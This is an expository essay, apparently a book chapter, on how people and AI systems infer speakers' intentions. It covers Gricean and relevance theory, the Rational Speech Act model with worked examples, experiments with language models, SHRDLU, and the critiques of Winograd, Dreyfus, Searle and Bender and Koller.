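In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, Perrault and Allen (1980) brought this reasoning into AI. They pointed out that the grammatical form of a sentence does not determine what the speaker is using it to do. They therefore treated requests and statements as steps in a plan, much as McCarthy had treated walking and driving. Each step has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow, and a listener works back from the utterance to the plan behind it. A program that did this for the car wash question could itself infer the goal of washing the car, which is the first line of Soru's derivation.

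People probably don't go through this reasoning every time someone asks for the salt, since the request is also conventional. Grice allowed that an implicature may become a convention, but he thought that any claim that this had happened in a particular case needed justification. The reasoning matters more when a speaker uses a phrasing that nobody has used for that purpose before.

### Relevance without cooperation

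Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson kept Grice's idea that listeners look for the speaker's intention, but rejected his cooperative principle and maxims. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) argues that the human mind looks for relevance in everything, including sights and memories, and that speakers take advantage of this.

They define an utterance as more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions it lets the listener draw, and less relevant the more effort those conclusions take. Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully say "We are serving meat" or "We are serving chicken." The second is more relevant because she can conclude everything she could from the first, and also that she can't eat the meal. The host could also say, "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46." This gives her the same information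 as "We are serving chicken," but it is less relevant because she has to do the arithmetic first.

Anyone who openly tries to communicate implies that the message is worth the listener's effort and is the most relevant one the speaker is able and willing to produce. Wilson and Sperber use this to derive a procedure in which the listener tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. A speaker who wants to be understood will have chosen words for which that interpretation is the intended one.

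The two theories treat silence differently. Suppose someone asks you a question and you pointedly say nothing, although you obviously know the answer. They would naturally conclude that you are unwilling to answer. Wilson and Sperber argue that Grice can't count this as an implicature, because a hearer derives implicatures by assuming the speaker is cooperating, and you are refusing to cooperate. In their own theory, your silence is the most relevant response you were willing to give.

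Wilson and Sperber's procedure also partly answers Bar-Hillel's objection that a machine could never sort through countless facts for the few it needs. The listener avoids this search by taking whatever comes to mind first and stopping early, which works only if the right facts come to mind first. Wilson and Sperber credit evolution with giving human memory this tendency, but a programmer would have to supply it some other way. They also hold that people compare effort and effect by intuition, without assigning numbers to them, so a programmer who follows the theory has little to calculate.

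In *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, Sperber and Wilson add that people understand utterances with a dedicated mental mechanism that has its own principles, rather than with their general ability to read minds. If so, a machine could reason well about beliefs and desires in general and still be bad at conversation.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman quantified listeners' reasoning about speakers with what became known as the *Rational Speech Act* (RSA) model. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes it as recursive reasoning, in which listeners think about how speakers choose their words and speakers think about how listeners will interpret them. This recursion could continue forever, so the basic model limits it to three layers.

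The bottom layer is a *literal listener*, who knows what words mean and nothing about speakers. On hearing a word *w*, this listener gives an equal chance to every object *o* that the word fits. If |*w*| is the number of objects in view that the word fits, then

*L*₀(*o* | *w*) = 1/|*w*| if *w* fits *o*, and 0 otherwise.

The middle layer is a *speaker*, who wants the literal listener to pick the right object and chooses among the words that fit it:

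*S*(*w* | *o*) ∝ exp(α[log *L*₀(*o* | *w*) − *D*(*w*)])

The symbol ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for each available word, then scales the results to add up to 1. *D*(*w*) is the penalty for using a word, which might be higher for a long one. The number α is the speaker's *rationality*. If all words have the same penalty, a speaker with α = 0 picks a fitting word at random, and as α grows the speaker comes closer to always choosing the most informative one. In their *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), Frank and Goodman give every word the same penalty and set α to 1. The speaker then uses each fitting word in proportion to 1/|*w*|.

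The top layer is a *pragmatic listener*, who works back from the word to the object by Bayes' rule:

*L*₁(*o* | *w*) ∝ *S*(*w* | *o*) × *P*(*o*)

*P*(*o*) is the *prior*, the probability that the speaker would refer to that object at all, before saying anything.

Suppose that a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table and the speaker may use one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". "Blue" and "square" each fit two objects, while "green" and "circle" each fit one. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 1/2 each. The speaker's choices are:

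| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For the blue circle, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1, which become 1/3 and 2/3 when scaled to sum to 1. A speaker who means the blue circle will usually say "circle", because that word alone identifies it, but no single word identifies the blue square.

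If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the probability that a speaker would say it for the blue square, 1/2, with the probability for the blue circle, 1/3. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available, which is Grice's reasoning about Quantity in numerical form. A more rational speaker strengthens the inference. With α = 2, the blue square's probability rises to 5/7, or about 0.71.

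Now suppose that the speaker can't see the green square and has been talking about circles all morning, so the priors are 0.25 for the blue square, 0.75 for the blue circle and 0 for the green square. The listener compares 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125 with 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, and the blue circle now has a probability of 2/3. Context has reversed the interpretation only by changing the prior, since the word, its literal meaning and the speaker's habits are the same as before.

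### How well the model predicts people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online in the United States. Each person saw three objects that varied in two features, such as colour and shape, and divided 100 units of betting money among the options. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group of 263 heard a word and bet on which object it referred to. The other 276 learned only that a speaker had used a word they didn't know and bet on which object the speaker meant, and their bets served as the prior.

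The speakers' average bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's predictions, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the listeners' had a correlation of 0.99. Some of this fit was easy to achieve, because anybody who hears "blue" will pick the blue object if there is only one. When Frank and Goodman removed the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, the listeners' correlation fell to 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, noticed that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17 per cent of the original trials. They repeated the study with 3,374 people and compared the RSA model with a simpler one, a literal listener who also uses the prior. The simpler model fitted the listeners' responses slightly better (a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87). Excluding predictions of 0 and 100 lowered the correlations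 to 0.61 for the simpler model and 0.52 for the RSA model.

The most telling trials had the same structure as the blue square example, with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot as the objects. As the model predicts, people who played the speaker used "mitt" 94 per cent of the time when they meant the blue mitt. Listeners who heard "blue" could therefore have inferred that the speaker probably meant the blue boot, but they chose it 49 per cent of the time and the blue mitt 51 per cent. With the priors that Sikos and colleagues measured, the RSA formula gives the boot about 61 per cent.

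The model fit the results of a second experiment better. Listeners who heard "blue" chose the boot 64 per cent of the time, which is what the formula gives with that experiment's average priors. But those who heard "boot" chose the blue boot only 45 per cent of the time, while the formula gives 60 per cent.

These experiments were single trials with strangers on a website, and listeners may think harder about a friend's hint at dinner. Other researchers have used RSA models to account for exaggeration, vagueness and politeness. But the correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that listeners reason about speakers, because a model that leaves out the speaker can fit the data as well.

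### Where the alternatives and priors come from

A larger objection, which would hold even if the model fitted perfectly, is that somebody must first supply the words the speaker might have used, the objects each word fits, and the prior. This is easy for a table with three coloured shapes. But the timid guest who asks "Don't you feel cold?" could have said "Please close the window", "It's a bit fresh in here", or nothing at all. A modeller must estimate how likely a timid guest is to choose each option, and how likely guests are to want a window closed, a jacket or an argument. These estimates require common sense, so the model relies on the ability that critics say machines lack.

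Frank and Goodman wrote that there was no way to calculate in advance how much an object would stand out to people in a given situation, so they measured it with a survey. This method isn't practical in conversation, because it would require a new survey before each remark.

Language models may solve this problem, since they can produce plausible alternatives for almost any sentence. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, tested this with the party game Wavelength. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue to help another player guess the number. For 70 on that scale, one person wrote "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. Qiu and colleagues recruited 708 participants and collected clues for 100 such problems, plus 40 guesses for each of the best clues.

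They then built an RSA model out of a language model. The language model's guess about a clue served as the literal listener, and the language model also generated the alternative clues, so the calculation no longer needed a hand-made list of words and meanings.

When guessing, the largest models came close to human accuracy without the RSA calculation, and adding it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models tended to put nearly all their confidence on a few numbers, which left the calculation little to adjust. They also often considered other possible clues without being told to when they reasoned in writing before answering.

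The calculation did help models give clues. The language model Qwen3 32B proposed 32 clues for each number, and the RSA step favoured those that would lead a listener to the right place. When people did the guessing, their average error was:

| Source of the clue | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 15.5 |
| Qwen3, reasoning in writing first | 14.2 |
| Qwen3, answering directly, with RSA | 11.9 |
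| Qwen3, reasoning in writing first, with RSA | 11.6 |
| People | 9.0 |

When the target was 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3's direct clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84 on average. With the RSA step, its clue was "novella", and they guessed 49. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", led them to guess 59. When Qwen3 itself was the guesser, its best clues produced a smaller error than the human ones, 6.8 against 9.9. Its predictions of how a listener would interpret clues evidently differed from how people interpreted them.

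The experiment answers half of the objection. The language model supplied the alternatives and the meanings, but Qiu and colleagues gave every number an equal prior, which is reasonable when the targets are spread evenly along the scale. The players also had no shared history, and each problem consisted of one clue and one guess. In the blue circle example, all the context came in through the prior, but the language model did not supply the prior in this experiment.

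### Training a model on what the speaker might have said

Researchers have also tried to teach language models to make the comparison without a separate calculation. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the method *counterfactual* reasoning. If the speaker had meant one thing, they would probably have used certain words. They used other words, so they probably meant something else.

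Park and colleagues train a language model on material it generates itself. The model writes short scenes, each with a question about what somebody means and an answer, and discards those it rates as poor. In one run it wrote 6,000 and kept 3,000. It then answers the questions, following instructions to compare what the speaker said with what they might have said instead. The researchers keep the answers that the model marks as correct and train it to produce the same reasoning without the instructions. A final round of training rewards the model for further answers that it marks as correct.

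On three tests of implied and indirect meaning, the training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 5.5 percentage points, from 78.7 to 84.2 per cent. To find out how much of this came from the counterfactual step, in which the model compares a remark with other possible remarks, Park and colleagues also trained a version with instructions only to think about the meaning in context. That version gained 3.0 points. So more than half of the improvement came from more general practice, and the counterfactual step added about 2.5 points. On one of the three tests, the two versions differed by only about one point, well within the margin of error.

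The pattern of mistakes supports the idea behind the method. On the test that Park and colleagues examined in detail, the model missed the speaker's intention in 22 cases, down from 40, and gave overly literal readings in 15, down from 30. The number of conclusions unsupported by the scene did not fall. The model had become better at looking past the literal meaning, but not at judging whether the situation justified its interpretation.

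No person wrote the scenes or the answers, so most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model. This is a good reply to the claim that a modeller always has to add that knowledge by hand. It also means that the model learned from its own predictions of what people would say. When Park and colleagues checked 100 of its judgements of correctness, people agreed with 80.

All the tests were in English, and what a speaker would have said in a different situation depends on local custom. Where people refuse food once out of politeness, a hungry guest and a full one both answer the first offer with "No, thank you." In the RSA formula, *S*("No, thank you" | hungry) and *S*("No, thank you" | full) are then both close to 1, so the host learns almost nothing from the answer about whether the guest wants more. A host who doesn't know the custom will do the same calculation correctly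 but wrongly assume that a hungry guest would have said yes.

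## The view that understanding requires taking part in social life

A traveller can read in a guidebook that guests refuse food once out of politeness, but people who grew up with the custom mostly learned it by offering and refusing food themselves. Several critics of AI hold that nearly all understanding of language depends on this kind of participation, and that stored facts and calculations about speakers cannot replace living among other people. One of these critics, Terry Winograd, first became known for a program that seemed to understand language without taking part in social life.

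### SHRDLU

Winograd wrote SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A person typed English sentences to the program, which controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table and into a box. Winograd (1971) reported in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* that SHRDLU took 5 to 20 seconds to analyse and respond to each sentence.

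SHRDLU kept a list of every object's size, shape, colour and position, and a record of what the arm had done and what had been mentioned in the conversation. It consulted both to work out what a phrase referred to. The word "the", for instance, made it search for one particular object that fitted the description. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user tells the program to grasp the pyramid, but there are three pyramids, so it replies that it doesn't understand which one. Later the user asks what the box contains, and the program lists a blue pyramid and a blue block. When the user then asks what is supporting "the pyramid", it answers "the box", because it has just mentioned one particular pyramid.

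SHRDLU could also use the state of the table to work out the grammar of a sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid already on a block, or to a block already in the box. SHRDLU first treated "the blue pyramid on the block" as a description and searched for a matching object. When it found none, it went back and treated "on the block in the box" as the destination.

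SHRDLU even did a little of the reasoning about speakers that Grice described. After it answered a question with "Yes, the green pyramid", the user asked, "What color is it?" The green pyramid was the obvious candidate for "it", but nobody would ask the colour of something just described as green. SHRDLU looked further back, found another object, and answered "red". Winograd (1973) explains in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* that the program checked whether the user could already work out the answer from earlier sentences. If so, it assumed the user meant something else.

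Winograd deliberately chose a tiny world for SHRDLU because he thought it folly to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation. His examples show that understanding language can take social knowledge, which SHRDLU's world of blocks left out. In one, Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to be Sam and Bill, because whoever does the inviting pays. In another pair of sentences, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". "They" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, and readers can tell which only if they know something about councilmen and demonstrators.

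esoteric.codes' *Lessons from Early AI on Cognition and Reasoning* puts the failure to extend SHRDLU down to databases that soon outgrew the hardware. Faster machines would have helped, but somebody would still have had to write the procedures for each new subject. Winograd himself named a different shortcoming in 1973. Suppose that a speaker mentions dropping a Coke bottle on a table and adds that "it broke". Either the bottle or the table may have broken. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, it was the bottle, and if the speaker has asked for the toolbox, it was the table. Listeners know this because they ask what the speaker is "getting at", and Winograd admitted that SHRDLU made only the most primitive use of such reasoning.

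### Winograd's change of mind

In 1973 Winograd moved to Stanford, where he came to doubt that better programs of the same kind would ever close this gap. He had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of AI and met Fernando Flores, a former finance minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Their book *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Flores and Winograd, 1986) is about the design of computers but draws heavily on philosophy.

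Flores and Winograd give an example in which somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a second person says yes. The first person looks, sees none and asks where it is. "In the cells of the eggplant," says the second. The answer was true, and a program that searched a list of the refrigerator's contents might well have given it. Grice would say that it broke the maxim of Relation. Flores and Winograd instead fault the speaker for failing to meet a commitment. In their view, people who answer a question commit themselves both to the truth of the answer and to its being useful to the person who asked, who in this case wanted a drink.

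On this account, people use language mainly to coordinate what they do. When one person makes a request, the other promises to carry it out, declines, or offers something else. After a promise, the second person eventually reports that the job is done, and the first accepts the result or objects to it. Understanding "Could you have this ready by Friday?" means knowing what you would commit yourself to by saying yes. SHRDLU replied "OK" when it carried out a command, but nobody could hold it responsible for doing the job badly.

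Flores and Winograd also had an explanation for why programs like SHRDLU broke down outside their worlds. In a passage that Rutgers University's *Creativity And Commitment* quotes, they argue that anyone who analyses a situation into objects and properties creates a "blindness" to whatever those terms can't express. A programmer has to choose the terms before the program runs. People meet the same limits, but they can notice that something has gone wrong and find new terms.

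Winograd and Flores concluded that designers should stop trying to build machines that understand, and should build tools that help people keep track of their commitments to one another. Flores's company sold an email program, the Coordinator, in which users labelled their messages as requests, promises and so on. In a later essay, *Thinking machines*, Winograd wrote that he now saw more truth in the criticisms of AI than in its enthusiasts' predictions, and likened the intelligence of AI programs to that of a bureaucracy.

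Much of this view is persuasive as a description of conversation, but it confuses understanding commitments with being able to make them. A translator at a peace conference understands every promise made there without making any of them. A machine might likewise interpret commitments correctly without having the standing to make them. Standing does matter in practice. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, which made the company responsible for the commitment but did not establish whether the chatbot had understood the passenger's question.

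### Dreyfus on know-how and relevance

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traces the ambitions of AI back to Plato, who held that people know only what they can put into explicit instructions. By that standard, a cook who goes by taste has no knowledge of cooking. The philosopher Leibniz gave unwritten skills more credit. He noticed that they included the most important skills of every trade, but thought somebody could write them down, since a practice was only a more complicated theory.

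Dreyfus thought both were wrong. Most people stand at a suitable distance from whoever they are talking to, closer to a friend and further from a stranger who is coughing. They could not state a rule for this, and Dreyfus argued that there need not be one. They have a skill, acquired with a body and among other people, that lets them respond to the whole situation at once.

Dreyfus also has a separate argument against listing facts, which is easier to examine. In *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), he uses the example of betting on a horse race. A jockey's past record is relevant to the bet, but goldenrod growing near the track is not, unless the jockey is allergic to it. A program therefore needs a rule about when goldenrod matters. It will have many such rules, so it also needs rules for choosing which to apply, then rules for choosing among those, and so on without end. According to the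 same notes, Doug Lenat tried to write explicit rules of relevance for Cyc and gave up after more than 1,000.

The exceptions multiply in the same way. The rule that a child who already has a kite won't want another for his birthday fails for marbles and cookies, because children generally want more of those. Dreyfus (1998) points out in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH* that this exception fails for a child with too many marbles or one giant cookie, and that the exception to the exception fails for the Cookie Monster.

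Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, proposed organising facts into *frames*, which resemble Schank's scripts. Each frame describes a typical situation and has slots with default values. Dreyfus recalled in 2007 that he had expected frames to fail too, because a program would need another frame to recognise which situation it was in, leading to a "regress of frames for recognizing relevant frames for recognizing relevant facts". The Yale program SAM had run into a small version of this problem, since it had to try all its scripts when none on its shortlist fitted.

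The regress follows only if a program must always choose a stored item by consulting another stored item. SHRDLU often stopped it with a crude mechanism that favoured what the conversation had mentioned last, without looking up another fact. A neural network stops it more thoroughly. Its training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the right considerations affect the output, and the network never searches a list of rules for the ones that apply. The regress is therefore a strong objection to Cyc but a weak one to language models.

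In a 1988 essay, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted two approaches to AI, manipulating symbols and modelling the brain, and were more sympathetic to the second. But they doubted that a neural network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

AI researchers had little patience with these arguments. Seymour Papert, who supervised Winograd's thesis, had already complained that readers praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions. In his reply to Dreyfus, which appears on The Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he wrote that his maiden Aunt Agatha believed the same things and expressed them just as well. The comparison is unfair because Dreyfus supported his conclusions with the regress argument, and Aunt Agatha had no such argument.

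### Searle's cat

Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, argues that even literal meaning depends on background assumptions. His example is the sentence "The cat is on the mat". Its *truth conditions*, the circumstances in which it would be true, seem obvious at home. Searle then imagines the cat and the mat floating in outer space, with the cat's underside touching the mat. There is no up or down there, so one could as well say that the mat is on the cat. The sentence has a definite application on Earth only because speakers take gravity for granted, although nothing in its words or grammar refers to gravity.

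Adding gravity to the meaning of "on" would exclude some successful uses of "The cat is on the mat". Passengers strapped into a spaceship could use the sentence to describe cats and mats drifting past the window, judging which way is up from their own seats. Searle also argues that one would have to add endless assumptions, each of which, once stated, would depend on others. This resembles Dreyfus's regress, but it concerns what sentences mean rather than how a program finds facts.

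Searle's other main example is an order for a hamburger. A waiter who brought one encased in solid plastic, or one a mile wide, would not have done what the customer asked, although the customer never ruled these out. In later work Searle considered the verb "cut", which has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", even though someone told to cut the grass should not stab it with a knife and someone told to cut the cake should not use a lawnmower.

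Such cases depend on what Searle came to call the *Background*. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) quotes his definition, "a set of nonrepresentational mental capacities", and says that the idea immediately caught Dreyfus's attention. Defenders of the ordinary view reply that a sentence has a fixed meaning of its own and that the background affects only how people use it. The dispute makes little difference for a machine that has to serve the hamburger, since it needs the background either way.

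Only part of the Background is social. Restaurants are a human practice, but even a solitary animal can cope with gravity. Searle's examples show that understanding a sentence takes more than its words. They leave open whether the rest must come from belonging to a community, or whether a machine could learn it from a large amount of text in which people order hamburgers and cut cakes.

### The octopus

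In 2018 a blog post set off a long argument on Twitter about that last possibility, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Two participants turned their side of it into a paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020).

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

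The octopus does well while A sends small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it answers, "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that when A wrote about similar things, and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus can't say anything useful.

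Bender and Koller use *form* for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth and hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve by an utterance. Meaning is then a set of pairs *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, each of which joins an expression from *E* to an intent from *I*, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent. Their argument runs as follows:

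1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intents.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
3. A system that learns only from form observes expressions and nothing else.
4. Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
5. Therefore a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

The opening premise is a definition that makes sense for conversation, where listeners try to work out what speakers want. Philosophers who think a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words would reject it.

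The second is clearly true of "Open the window!" It is less convincing when the subject is itself made of symbols. Bender and Koller count bank accounts and computer file systems among the things outside language. But much of a bank account consists of entries that somebody could print out, and a system that reads those entries has observed much of what the words are about.

The third claim is literally true, but it leaves out that people's intents affect which words they write and in what order. Bender and Koller themselves describe the telegraph messages as a "projection" of what A and B intend. They also discuss a system that learns from all the Java programs on a public website without ever seeing one run. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, which list inputs next to the correct outputs. Bender and Koller reply that the system's developers would have to equip it to recognise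 and interpret those tests. This seems doubtful, because a system that has to predict the next piece of text will predict the listed output better if it can work out what the program does.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, and a result that Bender and Koller discuss makes that premise less secure. By 2018 researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without showing the systems any translated sentences. The two languages share enough structure for a system to match them. So a system can sometimes learn a relation without seeing any of its pairs, if it has seen both sides. The octopus has seen only one side, so its task is harder. Bender and Koller say that if such systems ever translated as well as those that learn from paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They add that one might instead conclude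 that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, which would save the argument but make it difficult to test.

Bender and Koller give another reason why the octopus must eventually fail. People constantly have new things to say, so it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about facts in 1960. But a system can work out new replies or facts from a limited stock. How well it can do this is an open question.

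Bender and Koller's evidence from children supports the social view more directly. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen. Television supplies pictures as well as words, so the missing element was a partner. Bender and Koller infer that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone either. That goes too far, because a language model is trained on far more language than any child hears, and may learn differently.

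### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn by predicting strings of text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data reflect people's intents. Most models people now use have been trained on several forms of such data.

Captioned pictures connect words to things, so a model that has learned from them can pick out a coconut, which the octopus could not. The pictures help much less with intents. A photograph of the timid guest beside the draughty window shows a person, a window and perhaps a jacket, but not what the guest hopes the host will do.

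Human feedback comes closer. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like it. Their choices contain information about what people want when they say certain things, which the octopus never saw. But the judge usually didn't make the request and has to imagine what the asker wanted. If the judges don't share the asker's customs, the model will learn the judges' customs instead.

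A model can also learn from the results of its own actions, for example by writing a program, running it, and finding that it crashes. For Java this removes the obstacle, since the model now observes what programs do. In conversation the nearest equivalent is a user who says, "No, I meant the other one." A model that trains on many such corrections takes part in an exchange with people, but not quite in the way Flores and Winograd had in mind, because only the user suffers the consequences when a misunderstanding leads to a missed flight.

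### What the view predicts

If understanding requires taking part in social life, training on more text alone should improve models little on what people seldom write down, and training through interaction should improve them more. Models should do worst with the customs of communities that the training text describes mainly through outsiders' accounts. They should also fall behind people as a conversation goes on and two partners settle on their own names for things, which experiments on shared reference can measure. Someone might still hold that a machine doesn't understand, however well it does on all of this, because it can't make a commitment. That is a view about moral standing, and no test of language could refute it.

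Several predictions have already failed. Dreyfus emphasized a chess program's defeat by a ten-year-old, but The New York Review of Books noted that a later program, MacHack, beat him. Chess doesn't require taking part in social life, so his loss counts more against his judgement of what calculation could achieve than against the social view.

Bender and Koller made a more telling error, about arithmetic. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers that included seven, six and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only to predict text. In the same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was such a model. After seeing a few examples, it got practically all two-digit additions right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. Very few of the three-digit problems appeared in its training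 text.

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 about the bear, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Current models give sensible advice, but nearly all of them have had further training, so they don't test the argument as Bender and Koller framed it. They are a better test of what the Dreyfus brothers expected. These models have no bodies or human needs, yet the best of those that Philippov and colleagues examined seldom chose the wrong sense of a word in context.

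Dreyfus's narrower claim, that nobody would get common sense into a machine by listing facts and rules of relevance, has held up much better. Four decades of work on Cyc did not disprove it, and the systems that eventually did what he thought computers couldn't do were not built from such lists.

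## The view that context can be learned from text

Language models learn mainly from text. The idea behind them dates to the 1950s, when two linguists, Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain, argued separately that one can learn a good deal about a word's meaning from where people use it.

### The company a word keeps

The *distributional hypothesis* is that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In 1954, Harris gave the example of "oculist", which appears in almost the same surroundings as "eye-doctor" and in some of the same surroundings as "lawyer". Somebody who knew none of these words could infer that the first two mean the same thing and that "lawyer" has something in common with them. Harris knew that the inference could fail, since people say they "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after meeting somebody from Poland.

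Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, show that he meant more than the surrounding words. His "context of situation" included the people present, what they said and did, the objects around them, and the effects of their words. One of his students applied it to buying and selling in Libyan markets, and took account of the traders' occupations, origins and attitudes. Harris wanted linguistics to exclude all this, and studied only the surrounding text, which Farrell calls co-text as distinct from context. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that researchers in language technology mostly follow Harris's approach, even though they quote Firth.

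The view that text is enough rests on the assumption that Harris's distributional method can recover much of what Firth called the "context of situation". People's circumstances and aims affect what they write, so a system that studies enough writing may be able to infer those circumstances and aims.

Computers first applied the hypothesis by counting how often each word appears within a few words of every other. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "cherry" has a count of 442 for "pie" and 2 for "computer", and "strawberry" has a similar pattern. A word's list of counts is a *vector*, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors **a** and **b**:

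cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine of the angle between two words' vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when the words share no neighbours. In 2013, a method called word2vec produced shorter and more useful vectors by adjusting them to predict which words occur together.

### What predicting the next word rewards

Current language models also learn by prediction, but from everything that comes before a word. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, the model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a passage. Training then adjusts the model to make the word that did come next more likely. The penalty for each word is

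−log₂ *P*(next word | all the words before it)

Consider this story:

*Anna hid her husband's birthday cake, still in its cardboard box, in the oven and went out to buy candles. He came home early and decided to heat up a frozen pizza. When Anna got back, the kitchen was full of*

The next word is probably "smoke". The story doesn't say that the husband switched on the oven, or that he didn't look inside first. Readers infer both, because they know how people heat pizzas and that people keep surprise cakes secret. A program that used only the words "the kitchen was full of" might assign a higher probability to "people" or "food". If it gave "smoke" a probability of 2 per cent, its penalty would be 5.6. A model that inferred what had happened might give "smoke" 50 per cent, for a penalty of 1.

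Suppose the husband makes a sandwich instead. The two versions form a *minimal pair*, two items that differ in one small detail that should change the answer. Their last five words are the same, so only a model that has kept track of the situation can predict well in both.

If the story continued with Anna saying, "You were supposed to be at", the most likely next word would be "work". To predict it, a model has to identify who is speaking and what she had been planning. Training a model to predict billions of passages therefore reinforces whatever helps it infer who is speaking, what they want and what usually happens next.

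Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare learning concepts from text to astronomy. One can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Similarly, people's concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from it. Choi compared language models to human intuition. In a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, two monsters run through a tunnel, and viewers see at once that the one behind is hostile and the one in front is afraid, although their faces are identical. Viewers don't first consider and reject the idea that the monsters are running backwards. Similarly, a language model produces a plausible continuation without going through all the others.

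Training that rewards a model for representing situations doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so. The best evidence that it can comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, other programs could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had learned to represent the board and used that representation to predict moves.

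A model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan did less well. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but its performance collapsed when the researchers introduced unlikely detours, and the street map implied by its predictions was full of impossible streets. The difference seems to come from how much of the world the data cover. An Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence that a model trained on championship games failed, because good players reach only some of the possible positions, just as sensible taxi drivers take only some of the possible routes.

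Learning grammar also helps a model much more than modelling a situation does, since grammar and stock phrases help it predict nearly every word. This may be why models learn grammar first. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked an open model, OLMo 2, as it trained on text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). After 25 billion tokens, the model was more than 80 per cent accurate at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It took at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on stories about false beliefs, such as the husband's belief that the oven was empty. Even then its performance was erratic, and it got worse with further training on the stories where a character actually held a false belief.

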